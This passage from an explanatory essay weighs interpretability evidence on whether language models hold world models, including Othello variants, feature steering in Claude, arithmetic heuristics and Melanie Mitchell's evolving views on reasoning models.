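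The paper also includes a small test of three commercial language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force at ten of those positions, and asked for the missing values. They did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the training data for all three models included a great deal about Newton's law. This suggests that the models failed to recognise where the law applied. It is weaker evidence about whether they could use the law when asked.

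### One board for several games

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) gives better evidence that transformers can learn an abstract board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato, who thank Mitchell for comments on their analysis, trained networks about the same size as Othello-GPT on two games at once, with 20 million examples of each. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Another removes trapped discs from the board and also changes the starting position and the rule for legal moves. A third keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the names of the squares.

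The network largely used the same representation for both games, rather than a separate bag of rules for each. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary Othello and used them to edit the network's internal representation of the board while it processed a variant with altered rules. These edits changed its predictions nearly as well as edits made with probes trained on that variant.

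The probes for the game with scrambled names at first seemed unrelated to the ordinary probes. The average similarity between the two sets was 0.03, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The researchers then looked for a rotation that would line up one set with the other, and similarity rose to 0.98. For comparison, the same procedure gave 0.68 for random probes, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to line up even unrelated directions fairly well. The researchers also gave the network ordinary Othello moves, rotated its activations at one layer, and got nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game. A single rotation worked at every layer except the last.

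Chawla and colleagues found that the network handled conflicts between the two games' rules separately, using a small circuit in the middle layers that registers which game is in progress, particularly on squares where the games would give different results. When the moves so far were legal in both games, editing this circuit could push the predictions towards either set of rules. A shared representation of the board with a separate circuit for the rules is more organised than one would expect from a collection of heuristics tied to a single game.

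These results are compatible with Vafa and colleagues' because the networks had to do different things. Chawla and colleagues' networks had millions of games to learn each set of rules from, and using one board representation for both sets was an efficient way to do well at both. Vafa and colleagues' network had only 100 examples of a new task. A representation can be abstract enough to work for two games a network was trained on and still not help it learn a new one.

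*MetaOthello* shows a sign of the same limit. Some long sequences are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the game where trapped discs disappear, but they almost never come up in random play of the second game. On these sequences, the probes for ordinary Othello read the board with about 99% accuracy, while those for the other game were only about 67% accurate. In effect, the network treated the sequences as ordinary Othello, and its representation of the other game's board deteriorated. Neither team ran a more direct test of adaptation, which would be to train a network on ordinary Othello alone, give it a few hundred games with a changed flipping rule, and see whether it learned them faster than an untrained network.

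## World models in full-size language models

Othello-GPT shows what a transformer can learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. Mitchell's conclusion is about language models, which have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters, and only experiments on these models can show what they have learned.

### From maps to concepts

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Meta's language model Llama-2. They found similar representations of historical periods. These representations are maps in Andreas's sense. Word counts can roughly reproduce maps of this kind, so the results are weak evidence that the model has anything more than a map.

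A static map also can't show how facts change. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. A model that links the bridge to San Francisco would need to drop that link when a text is set in 1900. They suggest that a representation of the year could suppress the link, but they know of no experiment that has tested this.

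Beckmann and Queloz describe a more informative experiment involving the same bridge. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to break down the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, patterns that often correspond to one recognisable thing. One feature became active when a text in any language mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or when the model received a picture of it. The researchers then held that feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude, which would normally reply that it has none, answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

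This intervention shows that the model uses the feature, which is Mitchell's first test. Other features also suggest some abstraction. One responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and another responds both to written descriptions of eyes and to the colon in a typed smiley. In a March 2025 summary of later work, Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This may explain the carry-over between languages that Ng took as a sign of world models. But representing a concept requires much less than simulating how things behave. For example, a model could recognise bridges in every language and still be unable to work out what happens when a cable snaps.

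### Arithmetic and rhyme

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell mentions that other researchers had found collections of heuristics behind transformers' imperfect arithmetic. The most detailed evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts of the network that produced the answer. To find them, they replaced one part's activations with those it had produced for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted.

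In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to simpler facts, such as the first number being even. No single neuron of this kind can pick out 158, but their effects on the scores add up. For example, if another neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, the two together would put 158, 168 and 178 ahead of the rest, and a neuron for a narrower range could separate those three.

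Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get most answers right. They could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29%, from a starting average of 95%. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero.

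When the method failed in Llama3-8B, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it succeeded. A shortage of applicable rules doesn't explain the failures, since the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right.

This is strong evidence that the models calculate by combining many partial rules, but weaker evidence that they failed to learn something better, because the set-up excluded the most familiar alternative, column subtraction. That method requires separate digits, and each of these models receives a number such as 226 as a single token. Each model also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Othello-GPT was similarly limited, because its eight layers are too few to replay a game. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.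 They also chose the types of heuristic by eye, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the heuristic by more than 60%, so some of the matches may be loose.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, reports similar mechanisms in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how features inside the model influence one another. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum at about 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Beckmann and Queloz note that a further path also gives the last two digits as 95.

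An estimate of a sum and its exact last digit together give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by no more than four, because any other number with the same last digit is at least ten away from the correct one. This is a compact method for addition, though each half looks like a rule of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules, about ranges and remainders, and called the result a bag of heuristics. The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm is therefore less sharp than Mitchell's argument requires. It matters more whether the parts combine reliably for every pair of numbers, and in Llama3-8B they did not.

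Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It had evidently picked the rhyme in advance and written the line to lead up to it. This shows that a language model can plan more than one word ahead, but the plan concerns the text and not the world it describes.

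### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to build the most developed philosophical defence of language models. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, as with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects such features into facts and may update them as a situation changes. In principled understanding, it has a compact procedure that covers a class of cases, so it no longer depends on memorised examples.

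They place Othello-GPT in the second group because it keeps track of a changing board. Their evidence includes the success of linear probes and of the interventions. They also found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in a pattern like the board's grid. They are careful about this result because Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of the pattern in probes trained on random transformations of the moves, so the probing method may create some of it.

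Beckmann and Queloz see a further sign of understanding in the version of Othello-GPT trained on tournament games. Its predictions depended on squares all over the board, including some that had no effect on whether the move was legal. They compare this to how expert players consider the whole position. But that network also made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, so its dependence on so many squares might partly be a result of learning the rules less well.

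Their main example of principled understanding is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and another group of researchers trained to add numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The circle had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on others, but after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

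The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. In simplified form, its score for a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ is

$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ takes five values, each standing for a different speed of rotation. For 55 + 71 and $c = 13$, the bracket equals 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as possible. With $k = 1$ alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, which is almost as good. At a faster speed such as $k = 20$ it would score only 0.44. Faster rotations have other peaks in the wrong places, but only the right answer scores highly at all five speeds.

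This shows that a transformer can replace a table of memorised answers with a general method, but the conditions were unusual. The network had a single task, saw the same examples thousands of times and was penalised for large weights, which favoured simple solutions. Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models are under much less pressure to simplify and so accumulate many mechanisms for the same job.

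Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and more principled procedures, running in parallel. The principled procedures don't always determine the output. In one study they cite, researchers found a circuit in a language model that handled the logical form of an argument correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were. Another study offers some evidence that models do use the principled procedures to reason. When researchers removed the components that mattered for only a few inputs, the model became much worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

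Unlike most defenders of world models, Beckmann and Queloz reply to Mitchell by name. They cite her second post among criticisms that reduce language models to combinations of heuristics, and agree that the models struggle to discover new principles after training. But they argue that a procedure learned during training can still count as understanding, of a kind they call "crystallized" as opposed to "fluid". They present Mitchell as denying that the models have true intelligence, but her post makes a weaker claim, that the evidence for abstract world models was not yet strong.

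Beckmann and Queloz's account meets the first of Mitchell's four tests, because researchers have changed features and seen the output change accordingly. It meets the second, abstraction, most clearly for the small network that learned to add on a circle, and to a lesser degree for language-model features that work across languages and images. The result on the third is mixed, because linear features are easy to read but a model may fail to use the right mechanism when others outweigh it. On the fourth, adapting to new situations, they largely concede that language models fall short.

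Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks in general. He argues that they often have real understanding, but that it is "fractured" into pieces that each work locally. He leaves language models for separate treatment because researchers tend to confuse the question of whether a model understands language with the question of whether that gives it an understanding of the world.

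### Mitchell's later writing

Most of Mitchell's writing on this subject since February 2025 concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer. She introduced them in a column for *Science* in March 2025. *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes her explaining that developers build them on top of an ordinary language model. Reasoning models matter here because Andreas thought that writing out steps might move language models up his spectrum. Writing down its working also lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than it has layers.

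However, the steps that reasoning models write out may not reflect their internal computation. Mitchell makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), where she accepts that these models get better results but says that much of the text can be removed. The article describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's group replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found that performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes critical results from Apple researchers to a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. Much of this research used smaller open models, so it may not apply to the strongest current ones.

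In October 2025 Mitchell published a post on whether reasoning models abstract as people do. A study she worked on, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), addresses the same question using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around simple concepts. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers presented the puzzles as text or as images, varied how much reasoning the models did and whether they could use programming tools, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid.

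When the tasks were presented as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their stated rules captured the intended concept far less often than people's did and frequently relied on shortcuts. With images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, although they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models on text and underrate them on images. Mitchell's own remarks point to a weakness in this evidence, because a stated rule is also text the model generated and may not be the rule that produced the grid.

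Work from 2026 provides mixed evidence. *Reasoning Like Humans* (ICML 2026) reports preliminary tests on ConceptARC in which high-performing models were still much less reliable at the intermediate, conceptual steps than at producing the final grid. *From Interaction to Abstraction* (ICLR 2026) compares a leading reasoning model with people whose brain activity was recorded in a scanner as they learned new games. It tests whether the model behaved like the players and whether its internal representations predicted their brain activity, and concludes that reasoning models learn games as humans do. These results are evidence of a resemblance, but a representation can predict brain activity even if the model doesn't use it to choose moves. An intervention would be needed to determine whether the model does use it.

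By June 2026 Mitchell was putting her doubts differently. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that the strange errors of language models show that their world models, if they have any, "are not like ours". One of her examples is a school problem that asks how many kiwis someone has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday (44 + 58 + 88 = 190). Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Such errors are good evidence that the models don't reason as people do, but weaker evidence that they lack world models, because a representation could be causal and abstract and still be quite unlike a human one.

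Mitchell has changed her view of what the models can do more than her view of what they contain. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she says she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could achieve so much, and she calls it creative when a model joins two areas of mathematics to solve a problem. Five years earlier, she had said that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to a new domain. She now finds it hard to say, at least in mathematics, what transfer means for a model "trained on everything". This makes her fourth test, whether a model adapts to new situations, harder to apply, because it requires knowing which situations are new to the model. She hopes that research into the models' internal workings will eventually explain their limits.

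Recent results in mathematics challenge her expectation that bags of heuristics would fail on sufficiently novel problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems from several branches of the subject. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a question left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so if these systems rely on heuristics, the heuristics generalise much further than Mitchell's post would lead one to expect. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee the same robustness elsewhere, because developers can check mathematical answers and use them for training in a way that is impossible for most everyday situations. It also doesn't show whether a model finds its answers using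 an abstract model of the subject, a vast store of heuristics combined with trial and error, or a mixture of these. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute-force search, but its victory alone would not have distinguished that method from a human-like understanding of chess.
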